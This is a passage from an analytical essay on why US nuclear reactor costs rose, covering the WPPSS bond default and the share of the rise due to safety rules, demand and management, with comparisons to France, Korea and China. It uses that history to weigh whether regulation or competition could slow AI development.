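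### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The Washington Public Power Supply System had almost all of these problems. Seventeen public utilities in Washington State formed it in 1957 to build power plants together. Before its nuclear program, it had built only a small dam and a generating plant attached to a government reactor. In the 1970s it began building five large reactors of three designs at two sites, Hanford and Satsop.

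The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's energy planning body, describes how bad forecasts led to this program. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the Columbia River dams, warned for years of shortages. It prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which sent them to a regional committee, and the committee reported the total back to Bonneville. In 1976 an independent study persuaded Seattle that it could meet its future needs largely by saving energy, and the city refused to join the fourth and fifth plants. That July, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the two plants even if the plants never produced any electricity.

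The estimated cost of all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Engineers were still designing the plants as crews built them, so crews repeatedly had to stop and change finished work. The Supply System also sold new bonds to pay the interest on old ones. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest.

The Supply System's managers kept some of the bad news from investors. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988), they adopted budgets in 1980 that, by their own analysis, they had a 20% chance of meeting. That November, the Supply System's staff estimated that costs would rise another $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected the figure, and the Supply System never disclosed it. By the last bond sale, in March 1981, the Supply System had borrowed $2.25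 billion for the fourth and fifth plants, as much as it had originally expected both to cost. One was 16% complete and the other 11%.

The Supply System abandoned both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts, and that summer the Supply System defaulted on the $2.25 billion, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Only the second of the Supply System's plants opened, and it cost $3.2 billion instead of the planned $465 million.

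The court ruling caused the default, but the plants were already in trouble because of falling demand, poor management and the cost of borrowing. The Council does not separate design changes that the NRC required from those that the builders caused, so safety rules may also have contributed.

### Overruns on other large projects

If reactors went over budget mainly because they are hard to build, reactors in other countries should have done so too, and other complex projects should have had similar trouble. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, covers 180 reactors built in seven countries between 1969 and 2005. More than 97% exceeded their budgets. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar power. A few very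 large overruns raise the nuclear average, and the median was 65%.

Dams have large overruns without being subject to nuclear safety rules, which supports the view that the type of project matters. A common explanation for these overruns is low modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so crews soon get faster at installing them and a mistake with one does little harm. A dam or a reactor is mostly a single large job on a particular site, where one late task can hold up hundreds of workers. Reactors are also hard to manage. Cato cites research that found workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their hours because of problems such as missing tools and overcrowding.

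Coal plants are a problem for this explanation because they are also large and complicated, yet they overran by far less than reactors. Either reactors are much more complex than coal plants or safety rules account for some of the gap, and the averages can't show which. Most of the reactors were American or French, so the data are weaker evidence about other countries.

### How rules could add to the interest bill

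People who blame regulation can accept that high interest rates hurt and still argue that utilities paid so much interest because rules made construction take so long. The best evidence is a comparison of construction times. These rose from about 60 months to about 80 for reactors that received construction permits between 1966 and 1971, and averaged 120 months for those with permits from 1971 to 1974. Some utilities deliberately slowed work because they lacked money or customers, but their plants took only about ten months longer than the others. Construction times for coal plants, built in the same economy, rose from 58 months to about 60.

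Demand and interest rates therefore cannot explain most of the extra time. OTA attributed it to a large increase in regulatory complexity, and thought unfinished designs and inexperienced supervisors may also have contributed.

OTA estimated that, with 7% inflation and 12% interest, taking twelve years instead of eight to build a plant adds only about 10% to its real cost but about 45% to the number of dollars the utility has to raise. Raising the extra money was a serious problem for utilities whose investors were already losing confidence.

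Montgomery and Quirk concluded that shortages and bottlenecks caused most cost increases before 1970. After that, they thought the main cause was changes that opponents of nuclear power had won in the licensing process, including stricter safety standards and environmental reviews. The Energy Information Administration did not consider regulation a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but thought that rules could add enough time and cost to make coal the better choice. If so, regulation also affected some of the utilities that blamed finance or cheaper alternatives. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, accept that demand was weak and the industry immature before 1979, but argue that the Three Mile Island accident did much more damage.

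Falling demand is a better explanation for why reactor orders stopped than for why they didn't resume. In 1975 utilities already had too many plants of every kind on the way, so lighter rules could hardly have kept orders going. But lighter rules might have made reactors cheap enough to order again later. In 1984 utilities were still planning new coal plants, but OTA wrote that "no electric utility would seriously consider" nuclear power.

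### Demand and finance in AI

Someone who accepts this history should consider demand and finance before regulation when forecasting AI. Demand for AI is rising fast, so the main cause of the 1970s slowdown is absent. A utility with too much capacity could cancel a reactor and lose little business, but an AI company with more customers than it can serve has good reason to pay for compliance and keep building.

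That could change without any new rule. Utilities were confident in 1972 too, and Goldman Sachs's forecast that four companies will invest $5.3 trillion through 2030 also assumes that demand will keep growing. If companies build data centers for a doubling of demand for compute in a year, and demand grows by half instead, they will need only half the new capacity they planned, even though demand is still growing very quickly. Companies that had borrowed to build the rest would be in much the same position as the utilities of 1975, and construction could stop.

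A slump would probably slow AI research less than the slump of the 1970s slowed reactor construction. Data centers take much less time to build than reactors, so their owners don't have to forecast as far ahead. The growth of compute would slow, but developers could keep training models on the chips already installed, perhaps more cheaply if others were renting out spare capacity.

Regulation could still matter more in a slump, as it did for utilities, and rules that companies can easily afford during a boom could then slow them considerably. A three-month wait for approval is a small expense for a company that buys chips out of its profits. But a developer that rents chips with investors' money keeps paying during the wait, and may not be able to raise more once investors become nervous.

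## The view that AI is too unlike a reactor to be slowed this way

Some people accept that safety rules badly damaged nuclear power but don't expect the same to happen to AI, because a model lacks the features that made reactors easy to stall. One forum contributor described what an exact repeat would look like. Governments would keep changing the rules, so companies would have to abandon large training runs halfway, and AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers. Relaxing the rules later would not help, because the experts would have left and nobody would know how to build a language model at a reasonable cost. The contributor doubted that this could happen and thought vaccine research was a better example of regulation holding back progress.

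Anthropic's safety roadmap suggests that the most advanced AI may need governance "closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation than to today's approach to software". The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel quotes the passage with alarm, because he expects governments to abuse such powers. But a company can want oversight like the NRC's without expecting it to slow AI the way nuclear construction slowed, if AI differs from nuclear power in ways that would prevent this.

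### Four differences between a reactor and a model

Builders assemble each reactor on site, largely by hand, and the safety work starts again at each new site, with new data and inspections. According to *What Would You Do?*, an essay on energy technology, fission plants have "no magic software module that can handle all safety cases", so a small group can't write one for everyone else to copy. Solar and gas plants come closer to having one, because much of their safety depends on software in a factory-made inverter or control box.

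A model is itself software, so a developer can train it once and copy it at almost no cost. Suppose that C is the cost of building something, R is the cost of meeting the rules, N is the number of copies of a model, and c is the cost of running each copy:

cost per reactor = C + R

cost per copy of a model = (C + R)/N + c

Doubling R adds a lot to the cost of every reactor, but almost nothing to the cost of each copy of a model that sells a million copies. This holds only for rules about the model as a whole, such as a required test before release. A rule that a doctor must check every answer raises c, and selling more copies doesn't spread out that cost. Developers also replace their models often and would have to pay for testing each time.

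The second difference is how soon the money comes back. A utility could spend a decade building a plant before it sold any electricity. A reader who replied to Heninger in 2023 argued that a company could train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Because the benefits of AI would arrive sooner, the reader concluded, politicians would find strict rules harder to support. A short wait also adds little interest, but it can still hurt a developer. A model that comes out six months late has to compete with newer ones, while a reactor's electricity is worth about as much a year later. A waiting period could therefore do serious damage to a company if it applied only to that company, but would do much less if it applied to everyone.

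Costs have also moved in opposite directions. American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, whereas a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, according to Patel (2026) in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Rules that make AI more expensive therefore work against a rapid fall in costs. But only the cost of matching what a model can already do is falling this way, and the first model to reach a new level still takes enormous spending. Falling costs make it difficult to keep an existing ability rare, but they are weaker evidence about whether rules could hold back the frontier.

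Finally, Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize pointed out that Americans could do without new reactors because other fuels also make electricity. Critics of the comparison think nothing could replace a lead in AI. Patel compares AI to industrialization, which transformed every sector of the economy, and a country that refused to industrialize had no other way to get the same results. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also warns that authoritarian powers may build AI if democracies don't.

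### How much the differences prove

Each step of Heninger's ratchet, from higher costs to fewer orders to lost practice, depends on the one before, so the critics' argument can hold even if some of the four differences aren't real. If AI stays profitable under strict rules, for example, customers keep buying and developers keep their experts.

But a government can also stop a technology without making it expensive. Many countries ban human cloning, for example. Cheap copies and quick profits would give AI companies more reason and more money to fight a ban, but wouldn't make one impossible. Only the value of a lead in AI gives governments a strong reason not to impose a ban, so the view depends mostly on the argument about rivalry.

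Copying matters more when a government tries to stop a technology from spreading. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the best models within months. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly argues that helping another country with a nuclear program means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, while a model is digital.

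Kapoor and Narayanan also describe how the United States tried to restrict encryption software. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption code. Protesters printed the source code of one algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

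Encryption is a good precedent for open-weight models but a poor one for frontier training, which needs chips that nobody can copy. Those chips are a physical bottleneck of a kind, though Kapoor and Narayanan expect export controls on them to do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading widely. A rival that matches a new model within months has shown that it can copy the leaders, but not that the frontier would keep moving if they stopped. Heninger thought copying was much harder to prevent than invention.

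### Whether competition makes slowing impossible

The simplest argument from competition is that regulators have no choice. One forum commenter imagined that China banned advanced AI and Australia allowed it. Australia could use AI to mine places too dangerous for people and to build factories that make more factories. The commenter thought Australia would produce more than China within five to ten years, and China would have to lift the ban or stop being a superpower.

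Newspapers and magazines have made more conventional versions of this argument. Within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Leavy (2026) objected to it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to Quartz, an essay Amodei published in January 2026 implies that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down.

Another commenter replied that if competition always defeated regulators, no industry in a competitive country would be overregulated, yet many are. The commenter's explanation was that regulators don't respond to economic incentives, because the company, not the agency, pays for a bad rule.

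*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives many examples of valuable technologies held back by concerns about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people. Grace thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive, and knows of no explicit agreement among countries to avoid them.

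Grace also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This delay happened without anyone trying to stop the work, so large potential rewards don't guarantee that people will race to develop a technology.

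Nuclear power is a weak example of the same point. The commenter who thought the argument proved too much believed that better rules could make nuclear power ten times cheaper, and that every country had passed up the chance. A critic replied that once construction was paid off, electricity cost about $29 per megawatt-hour from a reactor and $28 from a gas plant. Even a reactor that cost nothing to build would have offered no saving over a paid-off gas plant, so countries that neglected nuclear power gave up much less than the commenter supposed.

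This objection doesn't undermine Grace's other examples, but few of them involve military power. A country without a strep A vaccine loses lives but not military strength. Governments find it harder to give up weapons. Heninger, who thinks bans can work, acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. The examples therefore show that not every valuable technology gets built, but they don't show whether states would give up a decisive military advantage.

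Whether AI offers such an advantage is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. If a small lead brings little advantage, a country can accept some delay. Bauschard then asks why a country that builds AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant should expect to stay in control. Grace further concludes that nobody who understands the danger has an incentive to build a machine that would probably destroy its owner.

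Competition may limit the length of a slowdown without ruling one out. Grace criticizes treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless. Amodei's plan tries to preserve the American lead by having companies in democratic countries slow down together, with government help, before or alongside an attempt to include authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf welcomes rules that change commercial incentives but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He also notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

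### Slowing use and slowing development

Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI as one thing that either advances or stalls. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates three processes: invention, which develops new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; and adoption, the decision to use the products. Each has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

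Nuclear engineers learn mainly by building plants, so a halt in orders also held back reactor development. But an AI company can keep improving a model even if hospitals and banks aren't allowed to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the distinction further with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a research organization called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast the models improve. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change.

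Their main example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether drug testing can become faster, for instance by using more computer simulations. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Rules on particular uses of AI don't affect what a company trains next. A medical regulator can require years of trials before patients take an AI-designed drug, but it doesn't control the chips that trained the model or the engineers who use the model to write code. A ban on AI legal advice protects lawyers' work but doesn't restrict AI laboratories.

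Rules on use can still affect development by reducing revenue. Suppose a developer's budget doubles every year, and new rules permanently remove a share s of it without changing its growth. The budget then reaches any given size late by

delay = log₂(1/(1 − s)) years

Losing a fifth of the budget causes a one-off delay of about four months, and losing half causes a one-off delay of a year. Rules on use would permanently slow the frontier only if they also slowed the budget's growth, for example by closing off most of the new markets investors were counting on.

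Slow adoption also does little to prevent misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. Strict rules in hospitals and law firms could therefore delay benefits while criminals used the same models freely. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer what they call resilience, such as finding and fixing security flaws in power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Patel would ban specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, whether a person or an AI carries them out. Both approaches are meant for a world in which frontier AI keeps advancing.

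Their forecast is less secure if AI can speed up its own development, because an AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but in their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and messier work. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own improvement. If he is right, a slow-changing economy would do little to slow frontier AI.

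### Where the three views disagree

The people who fear or hope for a repeat of nuclear history, those who blame demand and finance, and those who reject the comparison disagree on four matters of fact:

- What made reactors so expensive. If safety rules caused most of the increase, regulation can do great damage to an industry. If poor management and large, unfamiliar designs caused it, the same rules might cost an AI company much less.
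- What happens to politics after an accident. A ratchet needs public fear to last long enough to become law, and to survive attempts to repeal it.
- What rules can do to the cost of AI, the time it takes to develop, and the sites where companies can build. Cheap copying protects a developer against an expensive test, but not against a long wait or a town that refuses a data center.
- What rivals would do. If other companies and countries carried on at full speed, strict American rules would change who leads and might barely slow the frontier. If rivals depend on American models and chips, or also want to slow down, the rules would have much more effect.

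## How much of the rise in reactor costs came from safety rules

Almost everyone agrees that safety rules made American reactors more expensive, but people disagree about how much. A utility's accounts show what it paid an engineer but not why the engineer had to redraw a pipe support, so researchers have to infer the reasons. Some have broken down the cost of a plant by component. Others have compared reactors with coal plants, well-run projects with typical ones, and one country with another.

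### Paying for engineers and supervisors

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American reactor costs more than doubled with every doubling of capacity. To find out why, they examined the accounts of a standard Westinghouse plant. The reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but the plant became much more expensive, and indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. The largest items were head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

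Brian Potter gives a similar account in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), citing an engineering firm's estimate that the labor cost of a plant rose 18.7% a year from 1976 to 1988, while the cost of materials rose 7.7% and general prices 5.5%. At those rates, labor costs grew almost eightfold in twelve years, while general prices nearly doubled. More than half of the labor cost went to professionals such as engineers, supervisors and inspectors.

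Potter quotes an account of the Diablo Canyon plant in California from Charles Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*. When two components got in each other's way at an ordinary power station, the crew moved one. At Diablo Canyon, the crew had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and wait for a new drawing to be made and approved. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. While waiting, the crew packed up and started another job, then came back later and set up again. Builders also recorded the position of every foot of safety-related wire, the reel it came from, and the names of the people who installed it.

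In 1988, the contractor that compiled the federal cost database blamed the rise in reactor costs on the growing number of safety rules and standards, designers' reactions to them, work that crews had to redo, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and the low morale all of this produced. A contractor has an interest in blaming regulators rather than builders, but the list is plausible, and its causes are hard to separate. A crew might redo a wall because a rule had changed, because the drawings were wrong, or because designers had rushed the drawings to keep up with the rules.

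### The containment building

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes for one part of the plant. The containment building is an airtight structure of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive gas from escaping after an accident. They chose it because it is the largest structure that builders have to make to nuclear safety standards, and because its shape is simple enough to measure from published drawings. They modeled its direct cost, in dollars per watt of the plant's capacity, as a sum over its materials:

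cost = Σ (V/Q) × (f × p + w/v)

V is the volume of a part of the structure, Q is the plant's capacity, f is the fraction of the volume that the material fills, p is the material's price, w is the hourly wage, and v is the volume a worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labor cost of each cubic meter doubles, even if the drawings and the wage don't change.

The dimensions of the reactor building did not change between 1976 and 1987, but by the end of that period workers were installing steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly. Productivity fell across American construction, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction.

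After 1987, the containment building's cost rose mainly because of a new design. Westinghouse's AP1000, the reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, uses natural air flow between the building's steel shell and concrete wall to cool itself in an emergency. Because air has to pass between them, the two layers no longer support each other, and by 2017 the shell was five times as thick as in 1987. The new design also let builders use cheaper steel and install it faster, but the extra thickness added more cost than this saved. About 80% of the building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came after 1987.

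The researchers then matched each change to the activity that probably caused it. They attributed about 30% of the increase over the four decades to research and development, including the redesign. Another 30% or so came from safety inspection and quality control that interrupted work on site. Most of the remaining 40% came from crews getting less done for reasons other than direct rule requirements, such as poor morale or missing tools.

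### Why the 30% applies only to one building

In an Institute for Progress article, Potter takes this result as evidence that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1988. But the result covers only the containment building, over a longer period, and excludes indirect costs, which made up most of the increase for the whole plant. The building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987.

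Safety rules could account for a smaller share of the cost increase for a whole plant than for its containment building. The containment building exists for safety, so inspectors probably interrupted work there more often than in the turbine hall or the offices.

The share due to safety rules could also be much higher, because rules may have caused some of the costs that the researchers put under other headings. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required more detailed construction records, and companies set up quality assurance programs in response. The researchers counted part of the resulting slowdown as research and development. The NRC also required some of the redesign. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the AP1000, the NRC required it to change the containment building to withstand an aircraft strike. Eash-Gates and colleagues accept that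 safety rules may also have been an indirect cause of low morale.

The researchers had good measurements of how much productivity fell, but they used their judgment, based on engineering knowledge and published documents, to decide how much of the fall to attribute to each cause. In MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, Jessika Trancik, one of the researchers, puts more weight on the industry's inability to cope with changing conditions, which included surprises at particular sites as well as new safety rules.

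### Comparisons with coal plants

Coal plants offer a rough control, because the same utilities built them in the same economy. Multinational Monitor (1986) describes several early studies of completed plants. A team from Harvard and MIT found that reactor costs rose two to three times faster than coal plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Another study, done from 1979 to 1981, found that a reactor cost barely more than a coal plant of the same capacity at the start of the 1970s and over 50% more by the end of the decade. Coal plants also faced new rules by then, and the comparison included the expensive scrubbers that removed sulfur dioxide from their smoke.

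Wages and general inflation therefore can't explain most of the gap. But reactors were also new and quickly growing larger, so safety rules were not the only thing that set them apart.

DOE (1981), a US Department of Energy report, estimated that reactor costs rose about 10% a year in real terms early in the 1970s and about 7% a year later, and attributed the increase mainly to new safety and environmental requirements. An index of construction prices for nuclear plants rose only 2% a year faster than general prices over the same decade. Costs double in ten years at 7% a year but rise by only 22% at 2%.

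Komanoff documented a rise in the number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build a plant, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978 under the NRC and its predecessor. Builders added supports against earthquakes, separated backup equipment so that one fire could not destroy all of it, and shielded important parts from flying debris. According to a trade association that Komanoff cites, these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering. A 1980 study cited by Potter found that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176%.

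The trade association wanted fewer rules, so its estimate might be too high. Komanoff had no such motive, since he had written that energy efficiency and renewable energy would undermine the nuclear industry. Opponents and supporters of nuclear power both attributed rising costs to regulation, but opponents thought reactors needed the rules to be safe, while supporters thought many were unnecessary.

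The number of guides is still a poor measure of what they cost. As that number grew, plants were also getting larger, wages were rising and utilities with little experience were joining the industry, so the effects of these trends are hard to separate statistically. Komanoff found, for instance, that cost fell by 7% with each doubling of the number of plants an engineering firm had built.

### Costs before and after rule changes

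A sudden jump in cost when the rules change is better evidence that regulation raised costs than the two rising together over time. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus finds two such jumps. The first followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs decision, after which licensing stopped for about two years while the Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its requirements. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer on average and cost about 25% more.

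The second jump followed Three Mile Island. Plants under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times as high as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest, so the increase reflects additional work. Nordhaus and his co-authors suspected that licensing, delays and compulsory changes to half-built plants accounted for much of the increase.

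This kind of comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Utilities that built slowly in the 1970s because of bad management or lack of money were more likely to have unfinished plants in March 1979, so the later group included many projects already in trouble. The later plants were also larger. St. Lucie-2 in Florida was built quickly and fairly cheaply despite the new rules.

Nordhaus's 25% for the early jump is far below the 176% in the 1980 study, although both describe rules from about the same time. The two figures cover different groups of plants, and plants completed in the mid-1970s had avoided many of the requirements that a utility faced when starting a new one. The estimated effect of regulation can therefore be large or small depending on which plants a study counts.

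Nordhaus argues that much of the cost of regulation is in the plant itself, which people miss when they count only paperwork and years spent in hearings. The newest French reactor has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and Nordhaus estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. If so, faster licensing of such a reactor would save only part of what safety requirements cost.

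### Dividing the blame within a project

A recent study examines who was at fault when a nuclear plant cost more than it should have. It starts from two model budgets in the federal database, both for a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. One represents a small group of well-run projects and the other the typical American project. The well-run plant cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, while the typical plant cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Indirect costs made up about three quarters of the difference.

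Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modeled how the gap arose. With interest at 4% it came to $1.31 billion. Redoing work accounted for 48% of this, low productivity for 30%, interest for 18% and late deliveries for 4%. They then estimated how much of the extra cost each party caused and how much of it each party received in payment:

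| Party | Share caused | Share received |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% |

Who got paid on a reactor project is a poor guide to who was at fault. Creditors earn more interest when a project runs late, though they do nothing to delay it, and the regulator can delay a project without receiving any of the money. Builders and suppliers are also paid for other people's mistakes, and lawsuits are common.

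The regulator's 22% share depends heavily on assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues first assumed how skilled the designers and builders were, which determined how much of the repeated work each group caused. They attributed the rest to designs that were incomplete when construction began, and assigned all of it to the regulator because the NRC ordered changes so often in those years. If the builders were of medium rather than medium-high skill, their share of the whole overrun would rise from 26% to 38%, and by the study's equations the regulator's share of the repeated work would fall from 36% to about 15%. The researchers describe the model as stylized, and it doesn't represent any actual plant.

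A survey of nuclear construction workers, published in 1980, provides some evidence from real building sites to compare with the model. Each worker lost about 24 hours a week, not counting time spent redoing work. Waiting for materials and tools took 11 of those hours and waiting for inspections took 2.6, so inspectors directly caused little of the waiting. But workers could not always know why materials were late, and a rule change that disrupted a delivery schedule would have looked to them like bad management.

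Even a perfect version of this model could not measure how much of the historical cost increase came from rules, because the well-run plant of 1987 also had to comply with them. If a new rule made every plant $500 million more expensive, that cost would appear in both budgets and cancel out when the researchers subtracted one from the other. The model can detect rules that disrupted some projects more than others, but not the costs that rules imposed on even the best builders.

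The gap between the two budgets is still good evidence that management mattered. Forsyth and colleagues also cite the Energy Information Administration's finding that overnight costs were 35% lower when a utility managed construction itself instead of hiring another company.

### The dispute over 349 reactors

If American rules caused most of the increase, costs should have risen less in countries with other regulators. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected data on 349 reactors, 58% of all those built worldwide, because earlier research had concentrated on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, and fell steadily in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

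Koomey and colleagues thought the data showed nearly the opposite, with costs rising from the 1970s on in almost every country except South Korea, whose figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also distrusted the French figures, because the government auditors who compiled them had left €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs out of an €83 billion total and had reported costs only for pairs of reactors. They complained that nobody could check the figures for the other countries either, because Lovering and her co-authors had not published their data. The Breakthrough Institute's website now offers the data for download.

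The critics' main objection was that overnight costs leave out interest. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that including it would make the comparison worse, because economic conditions and financing differ so much between countries and decades that they would hide any change in the cost of construction itself. They also accused the critics of confusing the trend in what plants cost with the difference between a plant's estimate and its final bill. A plant can go far over budget and still cost less than the one before it.

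The 2016 figures leave out interest, so they probably understate the harm that regulation did to American utilities, many of which were finishing plants when interest rates were high.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues accept that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through new safety requirements, and only warn against exaggerating the accident's importance. They also approvingly quote the original paper's warning against predicting nuclear costs from one country's experience.

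### France

France had a central regulator and one state-owned utility, EDF, which built reactors in long series of the same design. Between 1970 and 2000 the country built 58 reactors for much less than American reactors cost, and finished them 2.6 years faster on average. EDF's chief executive, quoted by Potter, said that when an engineer had a clever idea in the middle of a series, the company saved it for the next series and changed nothing in the current one.

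French costs still rose. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that they had at least doubled by the 2000s, compared with about a tenfold increase in the United States. In the Belfer Center seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Shangwei Liu, one of the group, showed that costs stayed fairly steady within each design and jumped whenever EDF moved to a new one. The new designs were larger and more complicated, partly because French engineers wanted to replace American technology with their own.

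Arnulf Grubler, who later joined Koomey in criticizing the 349-reactor study, saw the French record as evidence that nuclear technology becomes more expensive by its nature. He argued in a 2010 paper that each generation of reactors was bigger and had more backup safety systems, so it needed more material per kilowatt. Lovering and colleagues answered that Japan and South Korea had avoided much of this by gradually improving a proven design.

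Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found in 2015 that building standard designs reduced costs in both France and the United States, while innovation raised them. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the first American plant of a design was usually the cheapest. Both findings can hold because American plants with the same reactor were far from identical. Different companies designed the rest of each plant, and the rules changed from one plant to the next. French builders repeated more of the plant under steadier rules.

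Flamanville 3, the first reactor of France's newest type, shows what happened when that stability ended. New requirements arrived while factories were already making its large components, and the industry and the certifying bodies had to agree on what the requirements meant, which added years. Liu and colleagues originally charted the plant at $4,000 per kilowatt, the bottom of the published range, but they later issued a correction reporting that the French Court of Auditors has put the figure above $10,000. The builders also had little recent experience, so the rules were not the only cause.

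### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea came later to nuclear power and built nine reactors of three imported designs before settling on a standard one. A single utility owned, designed and built the plants. Pielke puts the cost of the first reactor, begun in 1972, at about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Costs fell to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997 and were higher, between about $1,760 and $2,060, for the larger reactors begun from 2008 to 2013. The larger reactors also took longer to build, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts.

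The Korean figures would be the best evidence that costs can fall with experience, but no outside auditor has confirmed them. A Korean company's project in the United Arab Emirates gives them some support. It went about 25% over budget, a much smaller overrun than at recent Western plants, and its fourth reactor cost half as much as its first.

Japan's cost increase was between Korea's and America's. Reactors begun there in the 1970s mostly cost between $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt. For those begun from the 1980s on, the range was $2,200 to $5,700, but costs did not keep climbing. Japan also built reactors quickly, in about four years on average. Its record suggests that costs can rise substantially without the runaway increase that ended American orders.

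China has the most recent large program, with 58 working reactors in 2024, and usually builds a reactor in five or six years. Liu and colleagues found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have remained fairly stable since. They attribute the fall mainly to Chinese factories replacing foreign suppliers, since some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a larger share of domestic content were consistently cheaper. They also credit stable regulation, long-term government commitments and cheap state loans.

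Practice alone helped very little. Companies that had built more reactors put up the structures faster, but they took longer to install the equipment, which changed from one design to another and became more complicated. The second reactor at a site was no quicker to build than the first. China's low construction costs didn't carry over to Pakistan either. The same reactor costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and roughly twice that in Pakistan.

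Chinese costs are no better audited than Korean ones. Liu collected total investment figures from news reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments, and removed interest at an assumed 3.5% a year. Using 5% instead would lower the overnight cost of a plant that took six years to build by less than 5%, but errors in the reported totals could matter much more.

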